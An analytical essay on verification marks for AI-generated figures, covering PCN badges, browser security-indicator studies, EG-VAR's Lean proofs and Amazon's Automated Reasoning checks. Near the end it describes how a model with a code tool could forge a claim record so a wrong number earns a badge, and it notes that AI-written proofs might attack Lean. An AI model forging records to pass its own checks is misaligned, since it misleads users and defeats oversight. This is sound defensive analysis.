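With $p = 1/13$, withholding is better only if the harm is more than 12 times the benefit. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for most economic statistics. If better tagging left only two unverified numbers, one of them wrong, the harm would only have to exceed the benefit. Withholding therefore becomes more attractive as coverage improves.

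If a system withheld only the numbers that fail a check and left bare numbers alone, it would remove three correct roundings in this example and leave the wrong number on the screen. A system that withholds numbers therefore has to withhold bare ones too, but then it needs a way to exempt harmless numbers, such as the 3 in "3 reasons". It also has to repair the prose, because "growth slowed from [withheld] to 5.7%" is hard to use.

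Warnings keep the information on the screen, but they may lose their effect if most of them are false alarms. In the example, all three of PCN's warnings are false alarms.

### What people do when a mark is missing

Solatorio didn't test how readers respond to PCN's marks and leaves this to future work. Browsers have used a similar design since the 1990s. A lock icon meant that the site encrypted the connection with HTTPS, and users were supposed to be careful when the lock was absent.

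For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out tasks on its website in a laboratory. Some used their own accounts, and others played a customer with a test account. At the first of three successive logins, the researchers removed the lock and the "https" in the address. At the second, they also removed a picture that customers had chosen to identify the bank's real site. At the third, they replaced the login page with a full-page security warning.

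| What participants saw | Entered their password | Of those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No lock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture also missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The picture is the closest parallel to PCN's badge. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in if the picture was missing, much as PCN's documentation tells readers to be careful with unmarked numbers. Yet 92% of the people using their own accounts logged in without it. They saw a notice in its place that the feature was being upgraded, which gave them an innocent explanation. A reader who sees no badge may likewise assume that the feature doesn't apply to that number.

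The full-page warning stopped almost half of participants, but this doesn't establish that warnings work better than missing marks. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so they may already have been suspicious by the third login. The sample was also small and mostly students.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had passed an identity check. For two weeks, Chrome hid the name from 1% of users on its standard release, and another 1% served as a comparison group. Each group contained millions of installations.

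Hiding the name made almost no difference. Users submitted forms at a rate of 43.49% of page visits without it and 43.45% with it. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, they accepted 55.91% of the time without the name and 55.52% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with the mark fell significantly, but the researchers caution that natural differences in browsing volume could have affected this result.

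The websites in this experiment were genuine and still had a lock, so the people who ignored the missing name came to no harm. They might have been more careful on a site that looked suspicious. As a partial test, the researchers asked 1,242 people how comfortable they would feel logging in to a familiar site when the company's name appeared with the right country code, a wrong one or none. Comfort didn't differ significantly between the groups, and at most 8% in any group mentioned that the code looked strange. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt users rather than positive marks that users must notice for themselves.

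### Evidence that some people do notice

A later survey found that people were less willing to order from an online shop when the lock icon was missing. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 people an unfamiliar shop with a lock, a neutral icon or no icon. With the lock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with no icon.

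The effect depended on whether people noticed the missing lock. Only about a quarter of those who saw no icon mentioned it, and 17% of them would have continued, compared with 61% of those who didn't mention it. The survey asked everyone whether the shop was trustworthy and secure, which probably made them look for clues. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to the lock in real browsing.

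This may explain most of the difference from the earlier results. People can interpret a missing mark when someone asks them to assess trust, but they don't usually look for one while doing something else. An auditor checking an AI-written report may well notice a missing badge, but a person who wants a quick growth figure probably won't.

The survey also found that people misunderstood the lock when it was there. The lock indicates only a secure connection, but just 11% of respondents thought it meant only that. Another 59% expected a secure connection and further protections, and 30% expected other things but not a secure connection. About half of all respondents thought the lock meant that entering data on the site was safe, although a fraudulent site can have a secure connection too. Solatorio anticipates that readers may similarly take a PCN badge on a number as evidence that the whole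 answer is correct.

Google eventually removed both marks from Chrome's address bar. It moved the company name to a secondary panel in 2019. *EV UI Moving to Page Info* conceded that no single study proves the name ineffective, but judged that the research as a whole strongly supported the change. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that a neutral "tune" icon would replace the lock, to emphasise that security should be the default and to make site settings easier to find.

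Positive marks can still be useful, despite the second decision. In a passage quoted by Chrome Unboxed, the developers describe the lock as left over from a time when HTTPS was uncommon and the icon drew attention to extra protection. Once nearly every site had HTTPS, the lock did little to tell sites apart. AI answers with PCN are at an earlier stage, because many correct numbers still lack badges and the badge separates checked numbers from unchecked ones.

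### The implied truth effect

Replacing badges with warnings would create a different problem, because if a system warns about some errors, people may assume that everything without a warning has passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with news headlines.

Their reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a simplified version, a headline is true with probability $p$, fact-checkers examine it with probability $q$, and they make no mistakes. If they label only the false headlines, then

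$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{p}{p + (1 - p)(1 - q)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, this probability is 0.8. A reader who knows how the system works should therefore trust an unlabelled headline more than before, since a false one would probably have a warning. If fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine, only unexamined headlines have no label, and the probability returns to 0.5.

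In the first study, 5,271 people judged 24 headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw a warning on six of the false headlines that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.187 for false headlines with the warning, but rose to 0.229 for false headlines without one. This increase was small, although about a fifth of the participants asked about the unlabelled headlines believed that fact-checkers had verified them.

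The second study used bolder labels and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. With no labels, people said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. With "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. The implied truth effect reversed slightly, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about 20% lower than in the group with no labels. The "FALSE" stamps remained just as effective.

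This is the best evidence in favour of PCN's positive marks. If PCN showed only warnings, the one wrong number in the 40-number example would have no warning because it has no tag, and the implied truth effect would make readers more likely to believe it. The 27 badges make it clearer that the absence of a mark doesn't mean approval.

The headline study also suggests why missing marks can work in one setting and fail in another. Its participants saw stamped and unstamped headlines in the same session, and the instructions explained what the stamps meant. Bank customers whose login page lacked the picture had nothing on the screen to compare the page with. A long PCN answer with many badges resembles the headline study, so a missing badge may stand out. A short answer whose only number has no badge is more like the bank's login page, because it has no badged number for comparison.

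### How suspicious an unmarked number should be

Even a reader who always notices a missing badge needs to know how much it means. Let $w$ be the share of numbers in an answer that are wrong, and $\kappa$ the coverage. If no wrong number has a badge, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no badge}) = \frac{w}{w + (1 - w)(1 - \kappa)}$$

In the example, one number in 40 is wrong, so $w$ is 2.5%. The table shows how the meaning of a missing badge changes with coverage.

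| Coverage | Chance that an unmarked number is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 69% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 72% |

At 69% coverage, a missing badge triples the chance that a number is wrong, but 12 of every 13 unmarked numbers are still correct. Readers who check a few of them will usually find no errors and may reasonably conclude that a missing badge doesn't matter. At 99% coverage, a missing badge would deserve serious attention. Solatorio's claim that a missing mark is informative is therefore true in theory, but how informative it is depends on the model's tagging and on the policy.

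### Marking unchecked numbers explicitly

According to the World Bank's project site, everything without verification "stays visibly uncertain". This is true of numbers with a warning, but an unverified number without one looks like a number in any other text. The simplest remedy is a visible label, such as a grey underline with the words "not checked".

This adds clutter, and numbers that need no source would get the label too, unless the program can recognise them. A single line above the answer would be less intrusive, such as "27 of 40 numbers match the source; 3 failed the check; 10 have no source." It would be most useful when the model has omitted every tag, because "0 of 3 numbers checked" is much harder to overlook than three missing badges. The count would have to include numbers written in words, or the program should state that it counts only numbers written in digits.

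A panel with details can help people who want to know more. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, among people who had noticed that the lock was missing, the share who would continue with their order rose by 62 percentage points, to 78%, after they saw a panel stating that the connection was secure. The shop was legitimate, so the reassurance did no harm, but the panel didn't show whether the shop was honest. PCN's panel could similarly reassure readers about a number that matches its claim but appears in the wrong sentence. In the study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, seeing the sources didn't help readers find more errors. PCN's panel should therefore show the claim's indicator, country and year first, so that readers can compare them with the sentence, and the word "verified" after them.

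## Extending the guarantee to computed values and whole statements

PCN can verify a number only if a claim contains it. Suppose the claim set has Philippine growth of 5.7% for 2024 and 5.5% for 2023, and the model writes "growth rose by 0.2 percentage points". No claim has the value 0.2, so the number stays unverified, although simple subtraction would confirm it. Totals, averages, rankings and conclusions such as "you qualify for a refund" have the same problem.

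To check such a statement, a program has to turn it into a formula, fetch the values the formula needs and test whether the formula follows from them. The first step, *formalisation*, involves choices even when the arithmetic is easy. If the stored growth rates are 5.692 and 5.549, their difference is 0.143, which rounds to 0.1, but rounding the rates to one decimal place before subtracting gives 0.2. Checking "The Philippines grew fastest in the region" requires deciding which countries are in the region and finding a figure for each.

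If a developer can anticipate the calculation, the simplest solution is to have the data tool do it and return the result as a new claim, which PCN can check like any other. The research system EG-VAR and Amazon's commercial service Automated Reasoning checks handle statements that nobody anticipated. Both can prove that a formula follows from trusted facts or rules, but may rely on a language model to write the formula.

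### How EG-VAR builds a proof

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a workshop paper, presents EG-VAR, which requires a machine-checked proof for every verified answer. The proofs are in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a small program, the *kernel*, can check every step. An *axiom* is a statement that a proof assumes without proving.

One of Ren's examples uses a table about the Spanish Inquisition, which executed some people in person and others in effigy, by burning a likeness.

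| Tribunal | Executions in person | Executions in effigy |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 17 | 19 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 |

The question is how many more executions of both kinds there were in Córdoba than in Valencia. EG-VAR answers it in five steps:

1. **State the goal.** The question becomes a Lean formula. It asks for a number $n$ and four totals, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for Córdoba and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for Valencia, with evidence for each total and $n = (a_1 + a_2) - (b_1 + b_2)$.
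2. **Call the tools.** The model requests the four totals. An ordinary Python program computes 17, 19, 2 and 0 from the table and writes each result into the Lean file as an axiom.
3. **Connect the cells to the world.** A tool result concerns only cells, for example that the "executions in person" column adds up to 17 in the rows for Córdoba. A rule called a *lift*, also an axiom, permits the step from there to the number of executions in Córdoba.
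4. **Propose a proof.** The model supplies the answer 34, the four totals and their evidence, and a command to check that $34 = (17 + 19) - (2 + 0)$.
5. **Check it.** If the kernel accepts the proof, EG-VAR publishes 34 as verified. If not, the model sees the error message and tries again. After a fixed number of steps without a valid proof, the system abstains.

A model that omits the executions in effigy and outputs 15 can't complete the proof, because the goal requires all four totals. The system is also fail-closed, since it issues the verified label only after the kernel accepts a proof.

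Each table has its own lifts, and a table of country populations has 63. If a question needs a lift that the table lacks, no proof exists and the system abstains. It may also abstain on questions that a person could answer easily, because the kernel has no general rule that an average is a total divided by a count. Ren accepts this loss of completeness to keep the proofs short and easy to inspect.

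A wrong lift can certify a wrong answer. If a table of regions ends with a "Total" row and a lift treats the sum of the whole column as the country's population, every proof that uses the lift will double the figure. Language models did most of the auditing that Ren describes. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring kinds of failure but did not correct individual entries.

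### The two theorems and their whitelist

Lean can list every axiom on which a proof depends. This matters because a false axiom can make anything provable, and Lean's *Axioms*, part of the language's manual, warns that Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. Ren therefore defines a whitelist. A Lean file complies if every axiom behind the proof belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Permitted axioms |
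|---|---|
| B1 | EG-VAR's fixed library, about 1,000 lines of Lean |
| B2 | Lean's three standard axioms: `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` and `propext` |
| B3 | Axioms that the Python program writes, mainly tool results |
| B4 | The lifts for the table in question |

The proof must also depend on evidence from a tool, and it must not contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Theorem 3.1, "No unsupported VERIFIED outputs", applies if the system labels an answer verified and the answer's file complies with the whitelist. Every tool result behind the proof then comes from an earlier tool call that the system recorded, and every other axiom belongs to B1, B2 or B4. The claim about other axioms repeats the whitelist condition, so the theorem adds only the link between tool results and recorded calls.

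Theorem 3.2, "No deductive errors", states that every inference step in a verified output passes Lean's type check under the declared axioms.

Ren derives the theorems from three lemmas:

- **Checker fidelity:** if the kernel check succeeds, the proof establishes the stated goal from the declared axioms. Theorem 3.2 follows almost immediately.
- **Emission discipline:** the Python program writes a tool result as an axiom only after a successful call, which it has already recorded.
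- **Reserved names:** the names of lifts follow a fixed pattern, so the whitelist check can't confuse a lift with a tool result.

Ren proves the emission lemma differently from the first, by going through the Python function that writes the Lean file and listing every place where it can add an axiom. This is a careful inspection of one version of the code, so a later edit could make the lemma false without Lean detecting it.

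### Does the printed example pass the whitelist?

The Inquisition example checks $34 = (17 + 19) - (2 + 0)$ with `native_decide`. Ren writes that the kernel evaluates the equation, but this command runs compiled code to do the calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. A proof that uses `native_decide` therefore depends on Lean's entire compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

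Lean records this dependence as an axiom, which up to version 4.28 is `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that Lean would add a separate axiom for each computed result, and according to the Lean manual this change took effect in version 4.29. Neither kind of axiom is in B2 or fits the descriptions of the other groups. The printed example therefore fails the printed whitelist, and Theorem 3.1 does not apply to it.

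Ren reports that all the proofs in the main test passed the whitelist check, so the checking program may permit more axioms than the paper lists, or the real proof may use a different command. The answer is correct either way. A developer could repair the example with `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel do the calculation and should be fast enough for sums this small. Adding the compiler's axioms to the whitelist would also work, but an auditor would then have to trust the compiler and, in newer versions, read the statement of each new axiom.

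EG-VAR's checks fall short of Lean's own advice in a second way. Ren treats the language model as untrusted and claims that no error by the model can produce an unsupported verified answer. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, since commands in a proof can run arbitrary code. For high-risk uses, it recommends building the proof in a sandbox and comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy. Ren's checks, a kernel run and a list of axioms, should catch a model's mistakes but may not stop a proof that attacks Lean itself.

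### Results with prepared goals

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables. A pipeline of language models selected questions it classified as unambiguous and wrote the Lean goals and lifts in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions under four conditions.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Table only, one attempt | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |
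| All tools | 113 of 120 (94.2%) |
| Tools selected for each table | 114 of 120 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR with the selected tools | 120 of 120 (100%) |

The last two conditions used the same tools, but EG-VAR also had the proof checker and the prepared goal. One question was which time had the lowest local magnitude. The model without the checker answered 08:36, but the expected answer was a date, 27 November 1954. EG-VAR's goal specified a date, which removed the ambiguity before the model began. Ren acknowledges that proof checking alone doesn't explain this improvement. A fairer comparison would give the other model the prepared goal in plain English.

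The questions were also fairly simple, since 88% needed only one tool result. An appendix to the paper describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained because a lift was missing, and so lost a point. This conflicts with a perfect score, unless the case comes from an earlier run.

### Tests on altered tables

Ren then changed one or two cells in real tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training. In one table, Egypt's population became 12 and Yemen's remained 25,252,000. Sonnet looked up both numbers but still answered in all three runs that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR answered Yemen, because no valid proof from those numbers gives Egypt as the answer.

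The table shows how many of 20 answers followed the altered data. An extreme change made a value absurd, while a subtle one altered it by 10% to 25%.

| Change | Model | Table only | Selected tools | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Extreme | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Subtle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Subtle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

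EG-VAR followed the table every time, but its advantage over tools alone was narrow. Haiku, the weaker model, already followed the data whenever it had tools. With tools, Sonnet made errors only when comparing country populations and the economies of Madrid and Berlin. Ren had predicted that such errors would appear in at least three of five subject areas. With extreme changes, they appeared in only one, so Ren reported the failed prediction and designed a second test with subtle changes.

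EG-VAR's answer about Egypt and Yemen is verified but false. Its guarantee, like PCN's, covers agreement with the source, not truth.

### Results when the model writes the goal

Questions from real users don't come with prepared goals, so Ren repeated the 120-question test with the model doing the formalisation, but kept the prepared lifts.

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 (84.2%) | 105 (87.5%) |
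| Verified, but the formula was wrong | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Verified under a different, defensible reading | 5 (4.2%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Verified, but the benchmark had an error | 2 (1.7%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Abstained after Lean rejected the proof | 3 (2.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| Gave up | 5 (4.2%) | 0 (0%) |

For the Opus figures, Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong formula or given up, and kept Sonnet's results for the other 111. Opus might have made new mistakes on those 111, so its 1.7% error rate is a minimum.

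Of Sonnet's 112 verified answers, 4 (3.6%) were clearly wrong. If the five answers based on different but defensible readings also count as wrong, the rate rises to 8.0%. The boundary between errors and defensible readings is a matter of judgement. Ren counts a reading as defensible partly because the model recorded its interpretation, but the model also did this in some of the cases Ren classes as errors.

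The proof checker didn't make Sonnet more accurate than it was with tools alone. Of its 112 verified answers, 90.2% matched the benchmark, compared with 95.0% of its answers without the checker. Ambiguous questions and benchmark errors account for some of the difference, but these results aren't evidence that verified answers are more likely to be right.

The four wrong formulas look like ordinary misreadings:

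| Question | What the formula asked for | Verified answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hurricanes in September | Entries that are exactly "September", although the column has entries such as "September 1979" | 9 | 19 |
| Average value of the top five oil and gas companies | The average for all oil and gas companies | 241.6 | 276.06 |
| Difference in total goals between the best forward and the best midfielder | The difference in league goals | 6 | 7 |
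| Average prominence of Congolese peaks of at least 3,000 metres | The average for such peaks in any country | 2,345.8 | 2,606.25 |

In the earlier test, Sonnet with tools and no checker had also answered 6 to the question about goals. EG-VAR produced a machine-checked proof for the same wrong answer.

### Why a true theorem allows a wrong answer

Let $q$ be the user's question, $F(q)$ the formula that the model writes with its proposed answer filled in, and $\mathcal{A}$ the permitted axioms. For a file that complies with the whitelist, EG-VAR's theorems guarantee that

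$$\text{verified} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{A} \vdash F(q)$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The user needs a proof of $G(q)$, a formula that correctly expresses the question with the same answer. The theorems say nothing about whether $F(q)$ and $G(q)$ mean the same thing, and Ren explicitly excludes this from the guarantee. Lean's manual makes the same distinction between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means.

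In the hurricane example, the proof correctly establishes the number of entries that are exactly "September". If the model had proposed the right answer, 19, the kernel would have rejected it, because 19 is wrong for that formula. When the formalisation is wrong, the checker therefore checks answers against the wrong question. PCN has the same gap between a named match and a meaning match, but here the gap arises in translating a whole question.

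*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, defends systems in which a model formalises a statement and a sound checker such as Lean makes the final decision. It argues that the guarantee survives because the checker still certifies every accepted step. This is true of the formula, but the user wants to know whether the original sentence is correct. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system that checks facts taken from a source separately from conclusions derived from them. This helps to locate an error, but in the paper's natural-language tasks a model still extracts the facts.

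*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, looks for formalisation errors by having a model formalise a statement, translate the formula back into English, and formalise that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Disagreement reveals an error somewhere in the process, but agreement is weaker evidence that the formalisation is correct. If the first formula says "league goals" instead of "total goals", the English version and the second formula will probably repeat the mistake, and the solver will find the two formulas equivalent.

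Several independent translations of the original sentence would be more likely to catch it. Ren built a version of EG-VAR with three separate formalisers but did not test it. A simple consistency check would have caught the error about mountains, because the formula lacked the country filter that the model's own record listed as applied.

### How Amazon's checks translate policies and answers

Automated Reasoning checks is a feature of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service for controlling what chatbots say. The feature checks an answer against written rules, such as an airline's refund policy, instead of a table of values. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and the results below come from a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues.

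A language model first translates the policy document into variables and logical rules. For a park that charges 75% of the normal fee in low season, one rule would be that if it is low season, the fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. People can then inspect, test and correct the rules before the service uses them.

For each chatbot answer, language models extract the premises $P$ and the conclusion $C$ in terms of the same variables. With $M$ as the policy's rules, a logic solver tests whether

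$$M \land P \models C$$

which means that the conclusion is true in every case where the rules and premises are true. If so, the finding is "Valid". If the conclusion must be false, the finding is "Invalid", and if it could be either, "Satisfiable". Other findings cover premises that contradict the rules, text that the model can't translate and translations that disagree. Only "Valid" counts as approval.

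An and colleagues describe a senior who wants to visit a park in low season with a budget of $35.40. The chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The normal fee is $50, and the low-season fee is $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells credit at $0.60 per dollar of value. Using credit limits the discount to 25%, which raises the fee to $38.125, including processing. The visitor can cover $15 of this with credit bought for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.3375, which is within the budget. The solver finds both cases and returns "Satisfiable", so the chatbot's answer is not approved. Two language models asked to judge the answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly called it valid.

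To reduce translation errors, the service has three language models translate each answer and uses the solver to compare the results. In the default setting, all three must agree.

### What 99.4% soundness measures

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, 377 of them valid. They created most of the wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory ones. They ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and used policy rules that no person had corrected. They define soundness as

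$$1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

This measures how rarely a request leads to a wrong approval, but a reader of the mark wants to know how often an approval is correct. The service approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals, or about one in 18, were wrong.

A system can also score well on this measure by approving very little. If a program approved one answer in every hundred at random on this test, about a third of its approvals would be wrong. But these wrong approvals would make up only 0.33% of all decisions, so its measured soundness would be 99.7%, higher than Amazon's. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours abstention, and they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the service approves. They chose the measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often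 a request will get a wrong approval.

| Method | Measured soundness | Approvals that were correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses logic | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

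Requiring three translations to agree eliminated 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones, and the service now failed to approve 85% of valid answers. An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in regulated industries because a person can review the answer or a model can revise it. Whether it is acceptable depends on the cost of that review. Compared with the three language-model judges, the service made a third as many wrong approvals but fewer than half as many correct ones.

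Correcting the rules by hand can improve both figures. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test cases, several hours of human work reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5%. The sample is small, and the researchers held back only about a third of the tests during the revision. Before correction, one rule gave no refund to passengers who missed a flight that operated. The model had left out an exception, stated later in the document, for people whom the airline had refused to let board.

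Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will do this work carefully. Livshits argues that software developers who rely on AI tend to accept every suggestion, so they become the least reliable part of a process that asks them to confirm specifications. The concern is more serious for a user who wants a quick answer than for a company that corrects one policy and uses it thousands of times.

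The service can also help a chatbot rewrite answers that fail. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers with a "Valid" finding rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. But the same service judged the revised answers, so some may have passed because of a translation error. In a small independent check on 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable, the service eventually approved one revised answer, whereas the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

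### One word for a rate and a property

The solver in Amazon's service has a logical guarantee much like EG-VAR's. If the solver works correctly, a "Valid" finding means that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises and rules. Amazon's measured soundness of 99.4% covers the whole process, including the translation of the policy and the answer, and it includes ten counterexamples, which soundness in PCN's logical sense would not allow.

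EG-VAR's results with Sonnet as the formaliser can be put on the same scale:

| | EG-VAR | Amazon's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Property that logic guarantees | The formula follows from tool results and lifts | The translated conclusion follows from the translated rules and premises |
| Share of all decisions that were wrong approvals | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 3.6% | 5.6% |
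| Share of all decisions that were approvals | 93% | 11% |

Amazon's service looks safer in the second row and EG-VAR in the third, because Amazon's service approves so little. The tests differed too much to show which system is better. EG-VAR's figures also exclude the five different readings and the two benchmark errors.

The word "verified" can be used even when no solver checks the finished answer. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) uses Amazon's method to translate financial rules into logic, then places the rules in the model's instructions as guidance. The system reached 94.7% factual correctness on financial questions, which is a good result, but an accuracy rate gives no logical guarantee for any particular answer.

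A verifier for whole statements should therefore show the formula's meaning next to the mark. Amazon's service already uses fixed templates to turn policy rules into structured English, so no language model can misstate them. EG-VAR could do the same with its goals. A user would see "number of rows in which the month is exactly 'September'" beside the verified answer 9, and could spot the mistake if they knew that the table also had entries such as "September 1979".

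## Listing what the proofs assume

A proof about a verifier applies to the running system only if certain components, called the system's *trusted base*, behave as the proof requires. Lean can list part of the trusted base automatically because it records every axiom behind a proof. PCN has no such tool, so its developers have to write the list by hand.

### Where proved systems break

Solatorio describes PCN as loosely inspired by proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997 as a way to run untrusted programs safely. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may write only to its own part of memory. The program's author sends a formal proof along with the program. The recipient's software works out what has to be true for the program to obey the policy, and a proof checker tests whether the proof establishes it. If someone tampers with the program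 in transit, the check fails unless the proof still shows that the altered program is safe.

The recipient of a program doesn't need to trust its author, but does need to trust the policy, the software that works out what to prove, the proof checker and the computer that runs them both. If the policy doesn't mention network access, a program that leaks data over the network can still have a valid proof.

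In PCN, the language model takes the author's place. A number carries only a claim's identifier, and the verifier does the rest. But the verifier compares the number with outside data, so PCN's trusted base also includes the data source and the tool that fetches from it.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied how often such assumptions fail in practice by examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers and has to keep their data consistent. Their abstract, as quoted in Jones's *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), reports 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, gave clients wrong results or invalidated the proved guarantees.

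The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and searched for protocol bugs, but none of the 16 bugs they found was in the proved protocols. In a passage that Faria (2017) quotes in reply to Jones, they say the bugs were at the boundaries between the proved parts and everything else. Each of these boundaries has a counterpart in PCN.

| Where the bugs were | What this part does | Counterpart in PCN |
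|---|---|---|
| Specification | States what the system must do | The matching rule and the wording of the theorems |
| Shim layer | Connects the proved code to the network and the operating system | The tag parser, the link to the data tool and the renderer |
| Auxiliary tools | Run the proof checker and report its results | Build scripts and tests |

The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. PCN has both problems, since its soundness theorem covers only a set match and its monotonicity lemma fails for decimals.

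Three systems are a small sample, and the bug count doesn't measure how many errors the proofs prevented. The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs were effective. For PCN, though, the proof covers only a lookup and a comparison, which leaves out nearly all the code in a PCN application.

### A procedure for writing the list

The list depends on the property, so the first step is to write down exactly what the system should guarantee. After that, a developer can go through the proof as follows:

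1. Rewrite the proof as a sequence of events in the running program.
2. For each event, name the component that must behave correctly and what it must do.
3. Write down who can change that component, including suppliers who ship updates and attackers who can feed it data.
4. Describe what the reader and the developer would see if it failed.
5. Name a check that would detect the failure without relying on the same component. If there is none, write "nothing".

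A component belongs on the list if an attacker who replaced it could break the property being proved. For example, the property might be that every number with a badge agrees with the claim its tag names. A hostile language model could omit tags, invent identifiers and write any digits it liked, but it couldn't get a badge on a number that disagrees with the named claim, as long as it can't set its own matching policy or alter the claims. The model is therefore outside the trusted base for this property. The parser is inside the trusted base because a hostile parser could report every number as equal to its claim.

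Whether the model belongs on the list of assumptions depends on the property being proved. It belongs there if the developer wants to guarantee that most correct numbers get a badge, because that guarantee fails if the model leaves out the tags.

When a failure puts a badge on a wrong number, the answer still looks normal, so entries with this kind of failure and "nothing" in the last column deserve attention first.

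### The list for PCN

Most readers would expect a badge to mean at least that the number agrees with a correct figure from the named source. A proof of this property needs at least six assumptions.

| What must hold | Who can change it | How a failure shows | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source has the correct figure | The data provider | Badge on a false figure | A second source |
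| The data tool returns the right record with the right labels | The tool's developer, the provider | Badge on a figure for another year or series | A direct query to the source |
| The model can't write to the claim set | The application's developer, an attacker who controls a tool's output | Badge on an invented figure | A test with a forged record |
| The parser and unit converter read numbers correctly | The developer, authors of software libraries | Warnings on correct figures, or a badge on a figure 1,000 times too small | Test phrases with known values |
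| The code, policy and data stay at known versions | Package maintainers, the provider | The same answer gets different labels on different days | Version numbers stored with each answer |
| The screen shows exactly the text that was checked | The interface's developer, the browser | Badge beside a number that nobody checked | Comparison of the displayed text with the checked text |

The third entry is easy to get wrong. Solatorio's sample code keeps the model's own text out of the claim set, but it doesn't check which tool a record came from. If the application also gives the model a tool that runs code, the model could write a program that prints a record with the identifier 0328 and the value 6. If the application parses this output like any other tool result, the forged record enters the claim set and replaces the World Bank's record, which has the same identifier. The model can then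 write 6, tag it with 0328 and get a badge.

The soundness theorem still holds here, because the claim set contains a claim with the value 6. An attacker could try the same thing through a tool that fetches web pages. To prevent both, the application should accept claims only from a fixed list of data tools and assign the identifiers itself.

The parser and converter are easy to overlook because they do their work before the first step of Solatorio's proofs.

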